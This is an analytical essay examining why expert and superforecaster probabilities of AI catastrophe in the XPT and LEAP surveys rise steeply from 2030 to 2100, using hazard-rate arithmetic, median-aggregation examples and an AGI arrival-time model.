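# Why expert AI risk estimates change so much with the forecast horizon

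## What experts say about AI catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100

For some years, researchers have asked AI specialists and experienced forecasters how likely AI is to kill a large part of humanity, usually by a given date such as 2030, 2050 or 2100. Their estimates vary widely but rise steeply for later dates. Groups that put the risk by 2030 at a fraction of one percent put it many times higher by 2050, and higher again by 2100. Some increase is expected because a longer period gives any event more chances to happen, and experts may also expect much more powerful AI later in the century. But part of the increase may have little to do with AI and instead come from how people imagine the distant future or how surveys ask the question.

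In public debate, people usually express AI risk as "p(doom)", their probability that AI ends in disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists such figures for well-known researchers, from 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy. It also notes that many experts give no time period, and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe more broadly. Estimates without a time period don't show how risk changes with time. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, did give a period, putting the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

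Two surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, asked how likely an AI catastrophe is by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) took place in 2022. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in 2025 and asked about catastrophe in its ninth wave, in May and June 2026. Both defined an AI catastrophe as an event caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The XPT also asked about extinction, which it defined as a fall in the human population below 5,000. Both surveyed experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accuracy on mostly short-range questions.

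Rose Hadshar published the XPT figures below with the Forecasting Research Institute. The LEAP figures appear in the Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Each figure is a median, the middle answer when all the answers are ranked by size.

| Group | Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 2100 figure as a multiple of 2030 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | Catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 34 |
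| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 213 |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 150 |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 3,800 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Catastrophe | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | 17 |

How steeply the estimates rise depends on whether the rise is measured as a multiple or in percentage points. The least worried forecasters' estimates grow by the largest multiples. The superforecasters' median for extinction, for example, goes from one in a million by 2030 to nearly four in a thousand by 2100. In percentage points, the XPT's AI experts show the larger rise. Their estimate of catastrophe risk increases by almost twelve points between 2030 and 2100, while the superforecasters' increases by about two. Multiples also change a lot with small differences in a tiny starting figure. If the superforecasters'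 2030 median for extinction had been two in a million, the multiple would have halved, though hardly anyone would call that a different opinion about 2030.

The estimates grow by the largest factor between 2030 and 2050. The XPT experts' estimate of catastrophe risk rises fourteenfold over that period, then 2.4-fold from 2050 to 2100. Yet in every row of the table, more than half of the total risk falls after 2050.

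### The 2022 tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Bridget Williams, in another write-up with the Institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Only 32 of the experts worked on AI; the others specialised in biological risk, nuclear weapons, climate or long-run risk in general. The expert rows in the table are therefore based on few answers. Hadshar reports 30 for catastrophe and 29 for extinction, compared with 88 from superforecasters. A handful of different recruits could have moved the expert median substantially.

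The organisers recruited experts through existential-risk groups, university departments, company laboratories, and notices on blogs and Twitter, then screened the applicants for expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that gives a lot of attention to AI risk.

The tournament demanded much more of participants than an ordinary poll. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament to estimate the danger of biological catastrophe, describes the stages. Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next the organisers merged the groups so that superforecasters and experts could debate each other, and everyone submitted individual forecasts again. Participants debated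 59 questions and typically spent dozens of hours on them. *The Returns to Science* calls the result "the gold standard" for its own purpose, but adds that the forecasts may not be correct.

The organisers rewarded forecasters differently for near and far dates. For questions about 2024 and 2030, they promised prizes for accuracy, to be paid once the outcomes are known. Waiting until 2050 or 2100 to award prizes was impractical, so for those dates they used reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for how well they predict other participants' forecasts. The reward rule therefore changed between 2030 and 2050, which is also where the estimates rise fastest. This does not prove that the rule caused any of the rise, but it means that the difference in dates may not explain all of it.

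Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views, although participants had an incentive to share their best arguments. They also found that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely when feedback on their accuracy was less likely to embarrass them. The pattern fits that explanation, but it could also arise if people who worried about AI in 2022 simply did not expect dangerous systems before 2030. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require knowing when each participant expected such systems to arrive.

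The catastrophe forecasts have not yet been tested against outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that some of the tournament's short-range questions have resolved. The next batch will not resolve until 2030.

### The 2026 panel

LEAP is a standing panel that answers a new set of questions roughly every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that 339 experts completed at least one survey over the first three waves: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The Institute sought experts whom a policymaker might consult, such as highly cited researchers, contributors to leading AI models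 and research staff at prominent think tanks.

Each survey has five or six questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Experts receive $2,000 for completing a full year and can win further prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued written explanations.

People who worry about AI may be more likely than others to answer a survey about it. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of their expert respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people they had invited. When they gave those respondents less weight to match the invited group, the overall results did not change meaningfully. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check covered only the first three waves, which dealt with AI progress, science and the adoption of AI. Opinions about catastrophe are probably more closely related to ties to effective altruism than opinions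 about, say, electricity use are.

The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Its question covered a catastrophe "directly caused by AI", defined as one that kills, within five years, more than a tenth of everyone who was living when those five years began. Not every panellist answers every wave, but LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, so the LEAP medians probably rest on several times as many experts as the XPT's thirty.

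In the same wave, the median expert put the probability of a catastrophe of that size from any cause at 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, about double the 2% and 5% for AI alone. The median was much higher, at 62% by 2050, for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The panel therefore thought that AI was likely to cause harm but unlikely to cause it on the scale of 800 million deaths. Its estimates also depended on how fast AI advances before 2030. The median probability of an AI catastrophe on that scale by 2100 was 2% if progress is slow until then and 10% if it is rapid.

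The median expert estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 was 12% in XPT in 2022 and 5% in LEAP in 2026, but the two surveys cannot show that experts have become less worried. XPT's experts were AI specialists who had volunteered for months of debate about existential risk. LEAP's panel mixes computer scientists with economists and policy researchers, who fill in a form in under an hour, and LEAP weights their answers to match a target population. The starting dates also differ, so 2030 was about eight years away for the XPT participants and only four and a half for the LEAP panel. Any of these differences could move the median without anyone changing their mind. Measuring a change of mind requires asking the same people twice, which LEAP could eventually do because it is a repeated survey.

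### What "by 2100" means

The forecast horizon is the time between when a forecast is made and the date it refers to. For someone who answered the LEAP survey in June 2026, a forecast for the end of 2050 had a horizon of about 24 and a half years.

The probabilities in the table are cumulative, so each is the chance that the event happens at any time up to the given date. The XPT experts' 12% by 2100 includes their 5% by 2050, which includes their 0.35% by 2030. Subtracting gives a rough breakdown of the risk by period: 0.35 percentage points up to 2030, 4.65 from 2031 to 2050, and 7 from 2051 to 2100.

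An estimate of "12% by 2100" is cumulative, so it covers a catastrophe at any time from the forecast until 2100. The probability for a single year or decade around 2100 would be far smaller. Someone who thinks that all the danger lies in the 2030s, and that humanity is safe afterward, would give the same cumulative figure for 2050 and for 2100.

A cumulative probability can never fall as the date moves out, because whatever happens by 2050 has also happened by 2100. A higher estimate for a later date therefore shows neither insight nor bias, but the size of the increase can be wrong. A forecaster may raise the number so much that the later decades carry more risk than their other beliefs support, or may raise it too little. Someone who gives 5% by 2050 and 5% by 2100 has implied, perhaps unintentionally, that fifty years of further AI development carry no risk.

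There is a trap in the medians too. The survey organisers take the median separately at each date, so the resulting curve need not belong to anybody. Suppose that three people give these answers for 2030, 2050 and 2100:

- Ann: 0.1%, 1% and 20%
- Ben: 0.3%, 8% and 9%
- Cleo: 1%, 2% and 3%

The median estimates are 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 9% by 2100, but nobody in the group holds that combination of views. Ben comes closest, yet he thinks nearly all the danger falls before 2050, while most of the risk in the medians comes after it. The table shows how a group's median answer changes with the date. Understanding how individuals reason about time requires following each person's answers across the dates.

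### Rival explanations and the curves they predict

Several things could make the numbers rise with the date, and they do not all produce the same curve.

If risk estimates rise with the horizon only because longer periods contain more years, the hazard rate (the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before) is constant. While the probabilities are small, doubling the period then roughly doubles the risk, so the curve is close to a straight line from the day of the survey. The LEAP medians lie fairly near such a line, but the XPT experts' medians imply a yearly risk more than five times higher in the two decades after 2030 than before it.

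If risk depends on AI progress, it stays low while systems are too weak to cause a catastrophe, climbs around the time when a forecaster expects much stronger ones, and may level off later if people learn to control them. The rise should come at different times for different people, depending on their timelines, meaning their probabilities for when AI of a given capability will arrive. Many experts expect a great deal of AI progress in the middle of the century. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median LEAP expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists (roughly, AI that can do most of the non-physical work people are paid for), and, if so, puts the median date at 2050.

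Psychological distance is how far an event feels from oneself, here and now. If it distorts experts' estimates, they will give different probabilities to two equally long and equally dangerous periods only because one is further away. Their forecasts for a fixed year should also drift as that year approaches, even without news. The explanation is not specific to AI, so estimates of other remote dangers should show the same distortion.

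The Forecasting Research Institute has put similar questions to a group of four AI models. In September 2026, their median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. These estimates rise more steeply than those the LEAP experts gave a few months earlier. This is weak evidence against psychological distance as an explanation. A language model has no lifespan that would make 2100 feel remote, but it learns from human writing and could pick up human habits of thought, or the published forecasts themselves.

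Vague wording could also make estimates rise more steeply with the horizon, because a loosely described "AI disaster" might cover more kinds of event the further off the date is. Vagueness about severity is a poor explanation for these particular rows, though, since both XPT definitions set a numerical threshold for deaths or survivors, and the stricter one, extinction, shows the larger multiple. The words "caused by AI" are open to wider interpretation. XPT participants named nuclear weapons and bioweapons among the ways AI might bring about a catastrophe, and some LEAP forecasters told the Forecasting Research Institute that AI is becoming entangled with every path to catastrophe. On that view, almost any disaster late in the century would count as caused by AI.

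The format of the survey may also affect the estimates. A person who sees 2030, 2050 and 2100 together knows that the numbers should go up, and may enter plausible round numbers without thinking hard about any of them. If so, respondents would give much the same answers for a different set of dates, and asking them for a year instead of a probability could produce quite a different curve.

The XPT allows a rough first test of these ideas, because the same superforecasters also estimated other risks for the same dates. Hadshar reports their median estimates for a nuclear catastrophe as 0.50% by 2030, 1.83% by 2050 and 4% by 2100, an eightfold rise. For AI, the rise was 213-fold. Both questions asked about the same three dates, so the added years, the greater distance in time and the use of several dates probably can't explain the difference on their own. Expected AI progress is the obvious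 candidate, although the novelty of the danger and the loose meaning of "caused by AI" are also specific to AI.

The superforecasters' answers about natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, are harder to interpret. Nobody expects these to become much more frequent this century, so the estimated risk should grow roughly in proportion to time, and the period up to 2100 was a little under ten times as long as the period up to 2030. The median for extinction from natural causes rose about elevenfold, which is close to that. But the median for a natural catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people rose nineteenfold, from 0.0026% to 0.05%. A small difference in rounding could explain the excess because the numbers are so tiny. Still, estimates can rise about twice as much as the extra time would explain, even for risks that don't depend on new technology.

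## How much of the rise comes from counting more years

Simple arithmetic shows how much of the rise in risk estimates comes from later dates covering more years. That part needs no further explanation from psychology or from beliefs about future AI.

### From yearly risk to cumulative risk

Let h be the hazard rate, and suppose for now that it is the same every year. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − h. The chance of getting through two years is (1 − h) × (1 − h), and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − h)^T. Either the world gets through all T years or the event happens at some point, so the cumulative probability is

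P = 1 − (1 − h)^T

Some surveys ask for h directly. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters on the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models gain certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If the 0.3% held for 75 years, the cumulative risk would be 1 − 0.997^75, or about 20%, close to the 22.5% from multiplying 0.3% by 75. At 1.5% a year, the formula gives 68%, but multiplication gives an impossible 112.5% because it keeps adding the chance of a first epidemic even after one has happened. The AI catastrophe medians are all 12% or lower, and at that level multiplication causes little error.

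A constant rate is a strong assumption. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit software flaws, illustrates why. Under a constant rate, attackers are as likely to exploit a flaw on the first day after its disclosure as on the 300th. For AI, a constant rate would mean that the risk is the same in 2027 as in 2090.

The surveys give cumulative probabilities, so finding the yearly rates means running the calculation backwards. Call the probability by an earlier date P1 and the probability by a later date P2. The chance of reaching the earlier date safely is 1 − P1, and the chance of reaching the later date safely is 1 − P2. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of getting safely from one date to the other, for a world that has already reached the earlier one. If the risk runs continuously at a rate h, that chance equals e^(−h(t2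 − t1)), where t1 and t2 are the dates in years and e is about 2.718. Taking the natural logarithm and rearranging gives

h = −ln[(1 − P2)/(1 − P1)] / (t2 − t1)

If the rate varies between the two dates, the formula gives its average. The formula treats time as continuous rather than as a series of yearly steps, but for risks this small both methods give the same result after rounding.

### The yearly rates behind the medians

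The LEAP experts' medians of 0.3%, 2% and 5% date from about 4.6 years before the end of 2030. For the first period P1 is zero, since the catastrophe had not happened when the experts answered. The steps are:

- **To the end of 2030:** −ln(0.997) / 4.6 = 0.00300 / 4.6 = 0.00065, or about 0.07% a year
- **2031 to 2050:** −ln(0.98/0.997) / 20 = 0.01720 / 20 = 0.00086, or about 0.09% a year
- **2051 to 2100:** −ln(0.95/0.98) / 50 = 0.03109 / 50 = 0.00062, or about 0.06% a year

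The table applies the same steps to the XPT medians that Hadshar published. The tournament's forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, about 8.2 years before the end of 2030. The last column divides the ratio of the 2100 estimate to the 2030 estimate by the ratio of the number of years each covers. A result of 1 means that counting more years accounts for the whole rise.

| Group and event | Yearly rate to end of 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 | Multiple left after counting years |
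|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, AI catastrophe | 0.065% | 0.086% | 0.062% | 1.0 |
| XPT AI experts, AI catastrophe | 0.043% | 0.24% | 0.15% | 3.6 |
| XPT superforecasters, AI catastrophe | 0.0012% | 0.036% | 0.028% | 22 |
| XPT AI experts, AI extinction | 0.0024% | 0.054% | 0.039% | 16 |
| XPT superforecasters, AI extinction | 0.000012% | 0.0015% | 0.0070% | 400 |
| XPT superforecasters, nuclear catastrophe | 0.061% | 0.067% | 0.045% | 0.8 |

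Counting more years accounts for nearly all of the rise in the LEAP experts' estimates. Their median estimate of the risk by 2100 is about 17 times their estimate for 2030, and the period it covers is about 16 times as long. If the yearly rate had stayed at its pre-2030 level, the medians would have been 1.6% by 2050 and 4.8% by 2100, close to the 2% and 5% they gave.

Extra years account for only about three of the nearly twelve percentage points that the XPT experts' estimate gains between 2030 and 2100. Holding their pre-2030 rate constant gives 1.2% by 2050 and 3.3% by 2100, but their medians were 5% and 12%. Extra years account for almost none of the rise in the superforecasters' extinction estimates. At a constant rate, their estimate would rise from one in a million by 2030 to about one in 100,000 by 2100, but they gave nearly four in a thousand. Their implied yearly rate after 2050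 is more than 500 times the rate before 2030.

The XPT experts' median estimate for 2100 implies an average risk of 0.16% a year. At that rate, the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 would have been 1.3%, not 0.35%. So if the annual risk is constant, the 2030 estimate could be too low just as easily as the 2100 estimate could be too high.

LEAP's experts gave a much lower risk by 2100 than the XPT's did, yet their implied yearly rate up to 2030 is about one and a half times as high. This may be only because LEAP's forecast period started later. If the XPT experts had expected all of their 0.35% risk by 2030 to fall after the middle of 2026, their yearly rate for the remaining years would have been 0.076%, slightly above LEAP's.

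### How unusual are these shifts?

The superforecasters' implied rate of nuclear catastrophe stays between 0.045% and 0.067% a year, but their implied rate of AI catastrophe rises about thirtyfold after 2030.

Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, made the same conversion for the tournament's questions about pandemics that kill more than 1% of humanity. For genetically engineered pathogens, the biosecurity experts' medians work out to 0.18% a year up to 2030, 0.35% from 2030 to 2050 and 0.05% after that. The superforecasters' rates change much less, from 0.04% to 0.06% and then 0.05%. The experts' rate for non-engineered pathogens also rises by half after 2030, from 0.14% to 0.21%, although there is less reason to expect new technology to add to that danger.

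Clancy calls this "weak evidence" because most of the changes are much smaller than the spread of opinion and only 14 biosecurity experts took part. That seems right for a rate that rises by half or doubles. But the XPT experts' rate for AI catastrophe rises more than fivefold, though this is based on only 30 people, and the superforecasters' thirtyfold jump is based on 88. Noise of the size Clancy describes could make these jumps look larger or smaller, but it is unlikely to have produced them from a flat rate.

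### What a flat or rising rate implies

Someone who thinks every year is equally dangerous should give answers much like LEAP's, so a flat rate needs no psychological explanation. But LEAP's experts seem to expect AI to keep changing. The Forecasting Research Institute found that among experts who took part in both the panel's first and eighth waves, the share who thought AI's most likely place in history was as the "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. The panel's median date for artificial general intelligence, if it arrives this century, is 2050. If AI changes that much, it would be a surprising coincidence for a year in the 2040s to carry about the same risk as 2028. Better safeguards could offset the more powerful systems, but the two effects would have to cancel out almost exactly.

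An average can also hide changes in the yearly rate. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its four AI models for a forecast covering the next twelve months. Their median was 0.01%, compared with 0.47% by the end of 2030. This implies a rate of about 0.14% a year for the rest of the decade, 14 times the rate for the first twelve months. The rate then doubles to 0.29% between 2031 and 2050 and halves after that. LEAP's medians start with 2030, so the experts' average of 0.07% could include a similar rise.

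LEAP also asked for the risk under particular scenarios, and the implied yearly rate changes over time differently in each. In the Forecasting Research Institute's results for slow AI progress up to 2030, the experts' medians were 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. These imply 0.017% a year until 2030, 0.046% a year from then until 2050 and 0.020% a year after that, so the rate nearly triples and then falls back. For rapid progress the medians were 1%, 5% and 10%, which imply 0.22%, 0.21% and 0.11% a year, so the rate stays about level until 2050 and then halves. The yearly rate under rapid progress is about thirteen times the rate under slow progress before 2030, but only about five times after that. So people who give a flat rate overall may still expect the timing of the risk to depend on how AI develops.

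A steep increase, like the ones in the XPT, must have either a real-world explanation, such as more capable AI, or be an artifact of some kind. The arithmetic can't be used to tell which, because a forecaster with a careful model of AI progress and one who picked three rising numbers without much thought can give identical answers, which convert to identical rates.

The fall in most rows after 2050 could come from uncertainty about how dangerous AI is, as well as from an expectation that humanity will get AI under control. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that AI can never cause a catastrophe, and a 10% chance that it carries a 2% risk every year, forever. Their risk for the first year is 10% of 2%, or 0.2%. If 75 years pass without a catastrophe, the harmless possibility becomes much more likely, and the risk for the following year is only about 0.05%, even though nothing about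 AI has changed. Their cumulative estimate for the 75 years should be 7.8%, whereas a constant 0.2% a year would give 14%. This kind of uncertainty could easily produce the XPT experts' drop from 0.24% to 0.15% a year.

### The trouble with reading a curve from medians

A curve of medians need not be anybody's own, and the imaginary forecasters Ann, Ben and Cleo show how far this can distort the yearly rates. Leave Ann at 0.1%, 1% and 20%, and Cleo at 1%, 2% and 3%, but change Ben's answers to 0.3%, 4.5% and 5%. The medians are now 0.3%, 2% and 5%, exactly the LEAP experts' figures. With the LEAP dates, the yearly rates are:

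| Forecaster | To end of 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.022% | 0.045% | 0.43% |
| Ben | 0.065% | 0.22% | 0.010% |
| Cleo | 0.22% | 0.051% | 0.021% |
| Medians | 0.065% | 0.086% | 0.062% |

Ann thinks the yearly risk from AI will rise about twentyfold, Cleo thinks it will fall to a tenth, and Ben expects a dangerous couple of decades followed by near safety. None of them expects a steady risk, but a reader who saw only the medians would conclude that the group does.

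Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounts for roughly half of the total variation in LEAP forecasts across all questions, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. The near-constant rate in LEAP could therefore be a widely held belief or the midpoint of several incompatible ones.

The choice of experts can change the shape of the curve as well as its height. Hadshar also reports medians for the 20% of XPT participants who best predicted other people's forecasts. For the five AI experts in that group, the median forecasts for catastrophe were 0.03%, 0.5% and 3%, which imply yearly rates of 0.004%, 0.024% and 0.051%. Their implied yearly rate rises again after 2050, while the rate for the full group of 30 falls. Five people are too few to show which pattern is more typical of AI experts, and 30 is also a small sample.

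Rounding is a smaller problem, but it matters most for claims that a rate is flat. An answer of 0.3% might stand for anything from 0.25% to 0.35%, and 2% for anything from 1.5% to 2.5%. Within those ranges, the LEAP experts' rate could double after 2030 or fall by about a quarter, so the data fit a moderate rise as well as a constant rate. Rounding could not plausibly flatten the superforecasters' extinction curve.

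The way researchers combine answers also affects how steeply the estimates rise over time. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked machine-learning researchers when machines would be able to do almost all paid tasks better than the typical worker. They fitted a smooth curve to each of 289 people's three answers, then took the median of each of the two numbers that determine a curve's shape. The resulting group curve was steeper than one made by averaging everybody's probabilities year by year, although both reached 50% at nearly the same date. The extra steepness may be partly due to their type of curve, which assumes such machines will eventually arrive. Estimates of AI catastrophe never get near 50%, so they have no equally stable point.

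### What individual answers could add

The remedy is to calculate each person's rates first and then combine them. The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar in LEAP's ninth wave, though for causes instead of dates. It calculated AI's share of total catastrophic risk for each respondent and then took the median, which was 67% if AI progress is rapid. Dividing the group medians, 10% for AI risk and 15% for total risk, gives the same answer, so the shortcut can work, but the only way to know is to do the calculation both ways.

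The Forecasting Research Institute's *xpt-lib* contains the anonymised forecasts of the XPT's experts and superforecasters, with participant codes, each expert's specialty and the stage of the tournament at which each forecast was submitted. Anyone could use it to compare each person's forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 and count how many people's yearly rates rise, stay flat or fall. Since participants revised their forecasts, researchers could also check whether discussion made individual curves steeper.

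Nearly all of the 29 AI experts put the probability of AI extinction by 2100 between one in a thousand and near certainty, but their answers for 2030 spread over about ten orders of magnitude. This suggests that experts who roughly agree about 2100 differ greatly in how much their estimates rise from 2030 to 2100. The group's median multiple of 150 therefore depends heavily on where the middle answer happened to fall in the wide range of answers for 2030.

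Anyone analysing the files would have to decide how to handle zeros, because a person who answers 0% for 2030 and 1% for 2100 has an infinite multiple. Yearly rates avoid that problem because comparing them doesn't require dividing by zero. Some answers may also make no sense. Zhang and colleagues excluded 12 respondents whose probabilities did not increase with the date. Individual curves would be most useful alongside each person's timelines, because someone who expects very powerful AI in 2035 should expect the dangerous years at a different time from someone who expects it in 2080.

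## How expected AI progress shapes the risk curve

A forecaster who thinks that AI capable of killing hundreds of millions of people will probably arrive after 2030 but before 2100 should give a much higher risk for 2100 than for 2030. The rise then reflects a belief about when such AI will arrive, rather than a quirk of psychology or survey design. This is the strongest argument for treating steep risk curves as informative, and researchers can test parts of it with survey data.

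### The arrival-time model

Call an AI system dangerous if it is capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Let a(s) be the probability that the first dangerous system arrives in year s, and let r(k) be the probability that a catastrophe follows within k years of its arrival. A system that arrives in year s has T − s years to cause a catastrophe by year T. The risk by year T is therefore

P(T) = Σ a(s) × r(T − s), added up over every arrival year s up to T

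In the simplest version, a catastrophe happens either immediately after dangerous AI arrives or never. Then r is a single number and the formula simplifies to P(T) = A(T) × r, where A(T) is the chance that dangerous AI has arrived by year T.

Suppose a forecaster gives dangerous AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 60% by 2050 and 90% by 2100, and thinks its arrival would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe. Arrival by 2030 contributes 10% × 10%, or 1 percentage point of risk. Arrival between 2031 and 2050 has a 50% chance and contributes 5 points, and arrival between 2051 and 2100 has a 30% chance and contributes 3. The cumulative risk is 1%, then 6%, then 9%, although the forecaster thinks dangerous AI is equally dangerous whenever it comes. A second forecaster agrees about the danger but has shorter timelines:

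| Date | Arrival chance, longer timelines | Risk | Arrival chance, shorter timelines | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 10% | 1% | 40% | 4% |
| By 2050 | 60% | 6% | 85% | 8.5% |
| By 2100 | 90% | 9% | 95% | 9.5% |

The first forecaster's estimate rises ninefold between 2030 and 2100, and the second's rises 2.4-fold. Shorter timelines flatten the curve because they put more of the risk before 2030. They hardly change the estimate for 2100, since both forecasters think dangerous AI will almost certainly have arrived by then.

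The risk given arrival, r, doesn't affect the multiple, because it cancels when you divide P(2100) by P(2030), leaving A(2100)/A(2030). Two people with the same timelines should therefore have the same multiple, even if one's estimate of r is a hundred times the other's. Since A(2100) can't be more than 100%, the multiple can't be more than 1/A(2030).

That limit provides a check on the steepest curves in the XPT. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If they also gave dangerous AI a 1% chance of arriving by 2030, its arrival alone could raise their risk estimates at most a hundredfold by 2100. Their median for catastrophe rose 213-fold, about twice the limit, which rounding in their tiny 2030 figure could explain. Their median for extinction rose 3,800-fold, 38 times the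 limit, so arrival alone doesn't explain that curve. Arrival still mattered to them. Their estimate of extinction risk by 2100 more than quadrupled when the tournament asked them to suppose that AGI or a similarly transformative AI came by 2070.

A delay between the arrival of dangerous AI and a catastrophe could explain some of the excess. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes between the time until an AI system has certain capabilities, until humans can no longer change the outcome, until AI is visibly in charge, and until everyone is dead. Years could pass between these points. If a catastrophe always came ten years after arrival, the first forecaster's risk by 2030 would be zero, because no dangerous system existed in 2020. With arrival chances spread evenly within each period, the risk would be 3.5% by 2050 and 8.4% by 2100. Delay therefore reduces the risk by the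 largest proportion at the nearest date, which makes the rise steeper. The effect should be larger for extinction than for a catastrophe that kills 10% of people, if killing almost everyone takes longer.

### Do LEAP's timelines match its risk estimates?

LEAP asked experts about AGI and about catastrophe in separate surveys a few weeks apart, so the two sets of forecasts can be roughly compared. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and a median date of 2050 if it arrives by then, which implies about a 40% chance by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, if AGI comes this century, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 and a 75% chance that it arrives by 2065.

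If AGI is the dangerous system, dividing the experts' 5% risk by 2100 by the 80% chance that AGI arrives by then gives a risk of about 6% given arrival. The simple version of the model then predicts a 2.5% risk by 2050, compared with the experts' estimate of 2%. Their estimate of 0.3% by 2030 would require about a 5% chance of AGI by then, which is plausible given that they put the chance at 20% by 2039.

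This is encouraging, but a constant yearly risk fits the same medians about as well. LEAP's questions about particular scenarios help to tell the two explanations apart, because they specify how far AI has advanced by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is then a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. These are the experts' median estimates of catastrophe risk, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports them:

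| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 2100 figure as a multiple of 2030 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 25 |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | 10 |
| Rapid as a multiple of slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 | |

The estimates depend heavily on AI progress, and the curve is flatter when progress is rapid, as the model predicts. If the experts believed that every year is equally dangerous, whatever AI can do, the two rows would be identical. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk by 2100 to AI if progress is rapid, but only about 30% if it is slow.

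But the rapid curve is much too steep for the simple version of the model. In that scenario extremely capable AI exists by 2030, so there is almost no uncertainty about its arrival. If a catastrophe came straight after arrival or never, the three figures should all be about 10%. Instead, nine-tenths of the risk falls after 2030 and half falls after 2050. The experts may think that living alongside such systems stays dangerous for decades, or that societies will take decades to hand over enough control for a catastrophe on this scale. Some may also have entered higher numbers for later dates without either reason in mind.

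The difference between the scenarios also lasts longer than a delay alone would suggest. If slow progress in the 2020s only postponed dangerous AI by a decade or two, the two scenarios should have similar risks by 2100. In the worked example, the forecaster with shorter timelines gives four times the other's risk by 2030 but only about 1.06 times by 2100. In LEAP, however, the figure for the rapid scenario is still five times the figure for the slow one in 2100.

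One possible reason is that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt, as both optimists and pessimists on the panel argued in their written explanations. The speed of AI's arrival would then affect how dangerous it is as well as when the danger starts. Some panellists also expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before one killed a tenth of humanity, and that process would take time. In the formula, r would then depend on the arrival date too. Another possible reason is that experts treat slow progress up to 2030 as a sign that AGI may not come this century. The medians don't show how much each reason contributes.

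A fuller calculation can include both arrival and delay. The rapid scenario puts arrival at about 2030, so its answers can serve as rough values for r(k): 1% straight away, 5% after 20 years and 10% after 70. The experts' 80% chance of AGI can be split into four 20% chances of arrival, placed at 2035, 2045, 2058 and 2080 using their quartile dates. By 2100, AGI would have existed for 65, 55, 42 or 20 years, depending on the arrival date. Drawing straight lines between the three values of r(k) gives risks of 9.5%, 8.5%, 7.2% and 5%. Multiplying each by 20% and adding the results gives about 6%, compared with the experts' 5%. By 2050, only the first two arrival dates count, with risks of 4% and 2%. The same calculation then gives 1.2%, compared with the experts' 2%.

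The two surveys' answers therefore agree to within a factor of two, which is close for guesses about events decades away. The shortfall in 2050 may come from AI that is dangerous without being AGI, or from combining medians from different people.

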